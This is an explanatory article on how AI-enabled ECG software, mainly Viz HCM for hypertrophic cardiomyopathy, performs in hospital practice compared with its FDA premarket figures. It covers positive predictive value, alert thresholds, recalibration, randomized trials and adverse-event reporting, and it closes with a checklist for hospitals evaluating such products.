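Viz HCM has been in use long enough to compare its premarket results with its results in practice. Cleveland Clinic began running an HCM algorithm on its routine ECGs in February 2024. *Real-World Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiographic Analysis to Diagnose Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (Desai, Jadam and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as Viz HCM. By November 1, the algorithm had analyzed 103,492 ECGs from 45,873 patients and flagged 1,265 of them.

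| Flagged patients | Number | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Already had an HCM diagnosis | 511 | 40.4% |
| Received a new HCM diagnosis | 63 | 5.0% |
| Had no evidence of HCM | 691 | 54.6% |

Of the 1,265 flagged patients, 574 had HCM, a PPV of 45%, compared with 13.7% in the FDA's summary. The PPV was higher because HCM was more common among these patients, not because the software had improved. The FDA's figure assumes that one adult in 500 has HCM, but at least one patient in 80 had it at Cleveland Clinic, which has a specialist HCM center. At that prevalence, the error rates from the premarket study would give a PPV of about 50%.

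A flag is correct much less than 45% of the time when the patient has no known heart disease. Excluding the 511 patients whose diagnosis was already in the records, 63 of the remaining 754 flags were correct (8.4%), or about 11 false flags for each new diagnosis. The PPV for new cases depends on how much disease is still undiagnosed, and it was lower here than the FDA's 13.7% because the hospital had already found many of its HCM patients.

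The 5% is a share of the flagged patients, not of all patients with undiagnosed HCM. About one in 730 people tested received a new diagnosis. All 63 of these patients had an earlier clinical evaluation that did not find HCM, which suggests that the software helped detect it. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of them would have been diagnosed without the software or whether any lived longer because of it.

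The study also cannot show how many cases the software missed, because the researchers did not scan everyone it left unflagged. Cleveland Clinic reports 100% sensitivity at the lowest threshold, 0.85, and attributes this to the study's design, while the published abstract gives 95%. Neither number is comparable with the 68.4% from the premarket study. The results at a higher threshold are more useful, because they show that at 0.95 the PPV rose to 66% but the software missed about half of the cases the study had found.

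Desai consults for Viz.ai, though philanthropic donations paid for the study. According to a team member in Cleveland Clinic's *Advancements in HCM*, researchers checked the flags before informing the referring clinicians. Other hospitals may not have researchers to do this.

### More flags than the FDA's figures predict

At its premarket error rates and a prevalence of one in 500, Viz HCM would flag about 1% of adults. But it flagged 2.8% of patients at Cleveland Clinic, 2.1% at Mount Sinai in New York, and about 3% of ECGs in a study of five health systems. A hospital that planned its clinics from the FDA's summary could therefore get two or three times as many flags as it expected.

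Known HCM patients explain part of the excess at Cleveland Clinic, but false flags were also more common, affecting about 1.5% of patients without HCM compared with 0.86% in the premarket study. Many of the falsely flagged patients had high blood pressure or a narrowed aortic valve, which can also thicken the heart muscle. Patients had more than two ECGs each on average, which would raise their chance of a false flag if each ECG could set one off.

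EMJ's *AI-Enabled ECG Helps Identify Undiagnosed Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that the software in the five-system study screened nearly 146,000 ECGs in 2023, which would have produced about 4,400 alerts. Clinicians reviewed just under 70% of them, leaving roughly 1,300 unread. If the unread alerts were as likely to be right as the reviewed ones, software with 68% sensitivity would find only about 48% of cases in practice.

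The researchers enrolled 217 flagged patients for follow-up, and 17 of them (7.8%) received a new HCM diagnosis. That is close to the 8.4% at Cleveland Clinic, but the enrolled patients were a small, selected group. During the study, the researchers made the alert threshold stricter, which nearly halved the share of ECGs flagged. Reviewed alerts led to enrollment as often as before, but the stricter threshold may have missed cases that the earlier one would have flagged. Buyers have reason to ask which threshold the current version uses and whether the published sensitivity applies to it.

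Viz.ai is also sponsoring a registry of about 500 flagged patients, with a separate group for those whose alerts nobody reviewed, according to FindATrial's *VIZ ACCESS HCM multi-site registry of patients with ECG alerts*. That group could show what happens to patients when alerts go unreviewed.

### Thresholds that do not travel

A model can keep its ability to rank patients and still perform badly at a new hospital because its threshold doesn't suit the patients there. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025), a review of the field, gives two examples. A model for low ejection fraction had 92.6% sensitivity in outpatients at the site that developed it and 63.6% elsewhere, while specificity stayed at about 94%. The published figures imply that only about 40 of the patients elsewhere had the condition, so chance may explain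 part of the fall. A model that predicts death within five years had 75.8% specificity at its home hospital but 32.8% in more than 40,000 people from UK Biobank, a British research study, and chance can't explain a drop that large in so many people.

The same review found that most prospective studies took place where the researchers had developed the model, so those studies do little to answer the hospital's second question.

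Mount Sinai tried to solve part of the problem by recalibrating Viz HCM's scores for its own patients. A score of 0.9 from a neural network does not mean a 90% chance of disease. According to Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients*, the researchers worked as follows:

1. They ran the software on nearly 71,000 patients, and it flagged 1,522.
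2. Cardiologists reviewed the records and imaging of the flagged patients to decide who had HCM.
3. The researchers used logistic regression to convert each score into a probability.
4. They compared the calculated probabilities with the share of patients who had the disease.

In its simplest form, logistic regression fits this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

Here, s is the software's score, p is the probability of HCM, and the local data determine a and b. A doctor can then tell one flagged patient that the chance of HCM is about 60% and another that it is much lower, instead of telling both that the software suspects HCM. The clinic can also see the patients at highest risk first.

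Recalibration does not make the model better at separating sick patients from healthy ones, because as long as b is positive, it changes patients' numbers but not their order. The Mount Sinai team fitted its curve to flagged patients only, so the curve gives no information about cases the software missed. A hospital where HCM is less common would need its own curve, since the same score would mean a lower probability there. The researchers warn against using the probabilities to drop lower-risk patients from review. Viz.ai sponsored the work, and the corresponding author is a paid consultant to the company.

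### Randomized trials

Only a comparison between similar groups of patients, with and without the software, can show whether it changes their care or health. Researchers have completed several such trials of AI-enabled ECG software.

| Trial | Patients | Subject of the alert | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE (2021), primary care | 22,641 | Low ejection fraction | 2.1% newly diagnosed within 90 days | 1.6% |
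| Inpatient trial in Taiwan (2025) | 13,631 | Low ejection fraction | 1.5% newly diagnosed within 30 days | 1.1% |
| Trial during and after pregnancy (2024) | 1,195 | Low ejection fraction | 4.1% diagnosed | 2.0% |
| ARISE (2024), Taiwan | 43,234 | Heart attack | 82 minutes from arrival to opening the artery | 96 minutes |
| Mortality trial in Taiwan (2024) | 15,965 | High risk of death | 3.6% died within 90 days | 4.3% |

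In the EAGLE trial, giving primary care clinicians the AI result led to about five more diagnoses of low ejection fraction per 1,000 patients. The gain came mainly from patients with a positive AI result. Among these patients, 19.5% were diagnosed when clinicians received the result, compared with 14.5% in the control group. Both groups had a similar total number of echocardiograms, so doctors who received the AI result used them on patients who were more likely to need them.

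*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Most of the additional diagnoses were in patients with an ejection fraction of 31% to 40%, not in the mildest cases, which makes a benefit from treatment more plausible. But doctors ordered an echocardiogram for only 231 of the 629 patients the software flagged in the alert group. Mortality at 30 days was 4.3% with the alerts and 4.5% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

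A month is too short for treatment of a weak heart muscle to save many lives, and Bollmann and colleagues point out that neither EAGLE nor the inpatient trial was designed to show a benefit to patients. Ahmed and colleagues pooled the randomized trials for low ejection fraction, which followed patients for between 30 days and 18 months, and call for longer trials that measure hospital admissions and deaths.

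ARISE found that treatment was 14 minutes faster, a result closer to something patients would notice. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) reports the size of the whole trial, but the 14-minute gain comes from only 132 emergency department patients with heart attacks.

The mortality trial provides the best evidence so far that an ECG alert can save lives. The software estimated each patient's risk of dying and warned the responsible doctor when it was high. The alerts were associated with about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients over 90 days. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), which only just excludes no effect. Among patients whose ECGs the software classed as high-risk, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*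 (2026).

A buyer should be careful about applying that result to another product. The alert did not name a disease, so the trial provides little evidence about software that flags HCM or pulmonary hypertension. Several of the researchers declared financial interests in the system. The results of both Taiwanese trials with alerts for hospital patients depended on how doctors there responded, so a hospital with slower follow-up might see no benefit. None of the five trials tested Viz HCM.

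More outcome data are due for heart attack software. The DIFOCCULT-3 trial enrolled 6,000 patients at 18 Turkish centers to test Queen of Hearts. In October 2025, PMcardio (2025) announced shorter times to treatment, "up to five hours faster", and better short-term outcomes. Both results were secondary endpoints, and the five hours is a maximum, not an average. The company expected survival data in 2026. Syfrah lists a trial of AI for detecting blocked coronary arteries whose main endpoint includes cardiovascular death within 30 days. The last follow-up for that endpoint is due in August 2027.

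Researchers are also testing a modified version of EchoNext in a randomized trial called HEART-AI. They expect it to double the rate at which doctors diagnose structural heart disease within 90 days, according to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026). Even if they are right, the trial will show earlier detection but not that patients live longer.

### Why missed diagnoses rarely reach the FDA

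The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, and health professionals may report voluntarily. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for 36 of the 691 AI devices they studied: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

A lack of reports in MAUDE is weak evidence that ECG software is safe. Suppose Viz HCM misses a patient who collapses three years later. For a report to reach MAUDE, a doctor has to diagnose HCM, find the old ECG, discover that the software analyzed it without flagging it, and consider the miss a device problem. Even then, the software may have worked as described, since its label discloses that it misses cases. A crash or a lost file is much easier to recognize, which helps explain why malfunctions dominate the reports.

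The MAUDE reports cannot give an error rate either, because the database does not record how often hospitals use a product. Makers of some devices may also combine certain malfunctions in a summary report, so one entry can represent many events. In Europe, makers must publish field safety notices about corrective actions. Ren and colleagues found 179 such notices from 18 countries, concerning 39 of the 903 devices. Checking both sources is sensible, but neither includes cases that the software missed without anyone noticing.

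The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance proposes that makers monitor performance after launch, but the guidance would not be binding. Lee and colleagues suggest a stronger measure, clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Until the FDA adopts such a rule, a hospital has to require monitoring in its contract with the maker or do it itself.

### A checklist for buyers

**Reading the public summary**

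1. Match the FDA submission number and software version to the product on offer. A company may have several clearances with similar names.
2. Compare the indications for use with the patients and ECG machines that the hospital has in mind.
3. Find the reference standard, and check whether patients with and without the condition had the same test.
4. Judge the study's size by the number of patients with the condition, not by the total.
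5. Recalculate the PPV using the local prevalence of *undiagnosed* disease.
6. Look for results by sex, age, ethnicity and ECG machine, and ask the maker for any that are missing.
7. Search for recalls and adverse event reports, and check whether a change control plan allows the maker to update the model.

**Running a local test**

1. *Set the pass marks first.* The hospital should decide how many flags it can handle and what sensitivity it needs before anyone sees the results.
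2. *Run the software silently.* For two or three months, it analyzes every eligible ECG without showing doctors the output. Staff count the flags and separate patients who already have the diagnosis from the rest.
3. *Test it on known cases.* For a common condition, a hospital can use patients who had both an ECG and a scan. If 110 of 1,000 such patients have a low ejection fraction and the software finds 86% of them, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points. For HCM, a hospital may have only 50 known cases, which gives a margin of about 13 points at Viz HCM's sensitivity. That is enough to reveal a serious failure but not a small decline.
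4. *Check some unflagged patients.* If 300 of them have a scan and none has the condition, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. This is useful for low ejection fraction but not for HCM, where the expected rate of missed cases is well below 0.1%.
5. *Give every alert an owner.* A named person or team should have a deadline for reviewing each flag and a way to reach the patient. The hospital should then measure how many alerts they review on time and how many lead to a scan.
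6. *Keep counting after launch.* If the software normally flags 50 of 2,000 patients a month, chance alone will rarely push the count above about 70. A jump beyond that could come from a new ECG machine, a different mix of patients or a software update.
7. *Repeat the test after any change to the model, its threshold or the ECG machines,* and agree in the contract that the hospital can switch the alerts off if the software fails.
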